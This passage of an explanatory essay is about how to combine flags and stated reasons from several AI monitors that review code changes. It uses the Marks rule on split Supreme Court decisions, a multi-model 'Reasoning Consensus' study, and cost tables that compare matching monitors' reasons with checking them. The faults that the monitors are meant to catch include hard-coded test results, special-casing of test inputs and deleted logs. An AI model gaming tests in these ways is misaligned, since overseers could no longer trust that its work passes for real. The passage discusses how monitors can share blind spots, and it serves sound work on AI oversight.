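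A monitor's reasons are easier to check than a judge's. A person or program can open the invoice change and see whether the log is missing, but a court can't look up whether its interpretation of a legal doctrine is correct. When one real fault is enough to flag the change, checking the three reasons is better than either vote.

### The Marks rule

A court must also decide what a shared verdict means for later cases. Developers face a similar problem when they use past flags as examples for new monitors. If two monitors flagged a change for different reasons, it isn't obvious which other changes a new monitor should flag.

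Lower courts in the United States follow a rule from *Marks v. United States*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision. When a majority of Justices agree on the result but no single rationale has five votes, the holding is the position of those who supported the result on the "narrowest grounds". *Marks* applied this rule to an earlier obscenity case, *Memoirs*. Three Justices had joined one opinion in that case and two others had supported the result on broader grounds, so the opinion of the three governed.

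The rule is easiest to apply when one reason covers every case that another covers. If Monitor A flags hard-coded test results and Monitor B flags any special treatment of test inputs, Monitor A's reason is narrower, because Monitor B would flag everything that Monitor A flags. But if one monitor flags a hard-coded total and the other flags a deleted log, neither reason is narrower, because neither covers the other's cases.

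Courts disagree about what to do in such cases, as the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can’t Agree?* (2018) explains. Some treat an opinion as binding only if its reasoning is a logical subset of a broader opinion's reasoning, which leaves many split decisions with no binding rationale. Others follow whichever opinion has the narrowest result, even if most Justices rejected its reasoning.

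*Freeman v. United States* shows how odd the second approach can be. Five Justices agreed that some prisoners with certain plea agreements could seek shorter sentences after the sentencing guidelines changed. Four gave a broad reason, while Justice Sotomayor, the fifth, limited the result to agreements that expressly used a guidelines range. Most federal appeals courts treated her opinion as binding, although the other eight Justices had rejected its approach. The Supreme Court took up the question of whether her opinion was binding in *Hughes v. United States* but decided the case on other grounds in 2018.

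The Justices themselves disagree about how to apply the rule. *Beware the Ides of Marks* (Davis, 2021) identifies four competing versions of it and describes how, in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Justices took three different approaches to the same earlier decision.

Scholars have proposed alternatives that give less weight to a lone opinion. Re (2018) argued in a brief to the Court that a precedent should form only when most Justices expressly agree on a rule. Williams, in *Questioning Marks*, proposes that a judgment bind lower courts only in cases where every rationale that supported it leads to the same result. Under Williams's approach, the two flags on the invoice change would set a precedent for changes that both hard-code a result and delete a log. A change that does only one of these would remain an open question.

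Recording support for each reason separately also helps. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Justices held that an emergency-powers law did not authorize the President to impose tariffs. All six joined the part of the opinion based on the law's wording, but only three joined the part based on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for highly consequential powers. Because the decision lists who joined each part, lower courts can see which reason has a majority. A log of monitor verdicts could likewise list which monitors supported each reason.

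### Merging reasons into one graph

Other methods combine reasons and verdicts in a single score. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, developed one for questions that several language models answer independently:

1. Four models each write three chains of reasoning, which gives 12 in total.
2. Another model breaks each chain into steps and links every step to its premises.
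3. A program groups steps with similar meanings, and a model checks whether they are equivalent.
4. The method gives each step a weight, and the answer with the highest weight wins.

The weight of a basic fact is the share of chains that state it. For any other step, including the final answer,

weight = share of chains that state the step × average weight of its premises

If different chains reach a step from different sets of premises, the formula uses the set with the highest average.

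The three monitors that flag a change for different reasons all support the flag, but only a third of them support each reason, so the flag has an intermediate weight of 1 × 1/3 = 0.33. If they had all given the same reason, the weight would be 1.

The formula can also favor a minority answer. If five of 12 chains derive one answer from the same fact, and the other seven derive another answer from seven different facts, the minority answer has a weight of 5/12 × 5/12 = 0.17 and the majority answer has a weight of 7/12 × 1/12 = 0.05. This is useful if the shared fact is true, but it makes the error worse if the fact is misleading.

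Reasoning Consensus averaged 69.4% accuracy on 1,619 questions about law, science, medicine, stories and logic, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote over the same chains of reasoning. Two methods in which models see one another's answers scored 69.5% and 70.3%. Over three runs, Reasoning Consensus corrected 110 majority-vote errors and introduced 91 new ones, so its gain over the majority vote could easily be due to chance.

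The gain was clearer on questions that required expert knowledge, where the method was right and the majority vote wrong 58 times, and the reverse happened 33 times. When votes were tied, the method was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers. It did worse on logic problems whose correct answer was "uncertain", where it introduced nine errors and corrected one. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to show that a statement is neither proved nor disproved, so correct chains of reasoning share few steps. "No fault" verdicts may have the same problem, since two monitors can rule out different faults and both be right to pass a change.

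The method used 4.1 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as majority voting. Its accuracy depended on the model that extracted the steps, and with a weaker one it fell to 68.3%, below the 68.9% for majority voting in the same run.

Merging reasoning chains into graphs may help human reviewers most. Eighteen student volunteers had to find the central step behind the majority answer and the point where the competing answers diverged. They did this about equally well with the merged graphs (82%), the 12 original chains (82%) and a debate transcript (79%), but they took a median of 3.4 minutes with the graphs, compared with 5.1 with the chains and 4.4 with the transcript.

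In one tax question, for example, eight of the 12 chains wrongly assumed that a woman called Alice was the taxpayer. The graph shows where the four correct chains diverge from them, so a reader can check that assumption against the question. Counting the chains that support a step can't replace this check, and Parulekar and colleagues describe such support as "corroboration, not verification".

### Matching reasons or checking them

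A developer can check each reason against the evidence instead of asking whether two reasons match. If a monitor reports a deleted log, a program can check whether the file exists. If the monitor reports a hard-coded total, a program can run the function on another invoice.

The next table compares this with the review rule on the same 1,000 changes. The comparison assumes that the checker is always right, stops once it confirms a fault, and checks a reason given by both monitors only once.

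| | One defect | Shared lure |
|---|---|---|
| Review rule: changes a person reviews | 20 | 17 |
| Review rule: false flags caught | 8 of 9 | 4–5 of 45 |
| Checking reasons: checks needed | 87 | 120 |
| Checking reasons: false flags caught | 9 of 9 | 45 of 45 |

Checking catches every false flag in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the monitors' errors are related. On average, it would also clear less than one bad change, on which both monitors had named a false fault. The last column depends heavily on the assumption that the checker is perfect. Running the function on another invoice would show that a tax rate isn't a hard-coded total, but another language model might make the same mistake as the monitors.

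In the one-defect case, the review rule takes less work if a single check takes more than about 23% (20/87) as much work as a full human review. Matching tends to take less work than full review when the evidence is long or needs an expert. For example, a matcher can tell that two explanations name the same missing medical warning without knowing whether a patient needs it, which may take a clinician to decide.

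Checking a reason tends to take less work when it points to a line of code, a log entry or a test that a program can run. Checking also takes less work relative to matching as the number of overseers grows, because ten overseers that each give one reason produce 45 pairs to compare but at most ten reasons to check. Grouping similar reasons first can reduce the work of matching. For Reasoning Consensus, comparing steps in pairs took 1,247 model calls per question, while grouping them first took about 17, with no significant difference in accuracy.

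Neither method is enough for a pass, where someone also has to check that the reasons cover all the important kinds of fault.

### When the reason determines the repair

If a flag only blocks a change, a wrong reason does little harm as long as the verdict is right. The reason matters much more when someone uses it to fix the problem, as with the medical answer that lacked a warning about falling weights.

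In the one-defect case, the two monitors correctly flag 64 bad changes and give different reasons for 12 of them. For those 12, a repair based on one monitor's reason has a 48% chance of addressing the real defect. A repair based on both reasons has a 95% chance but usually includes an unnecessary edit. Acting on both reasons makes sense if edits take little effort and are harmless. If an edit could break something, checking the reasons first is better.

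When a change has several defects, keeping only the reasons that monitors agree on can be a serious mistake. In the five-defect case, the two monitors name different real defects on 65% of the bad changes they both flag. A repair that addressed only shared reasons would fix neither of those defects. The repair should cover every reason that passes a check, even if only one monitor gave it.

Sometimes the right repair depends on a choice that no overseer can make. One of Shashank's requests was for a checkout function with free shipping from $50 and a rule that adding items must never lower the total charge. These rules conflict, because a $49.99 order costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 order ships free and costs $50.00. All three models' programs violated the request. Two broke the shipping rule, and the third, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, broke the rule about adding items. If the author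 gives up the rule about adding items, Sonnet's program needs no repair, but the other two still do.
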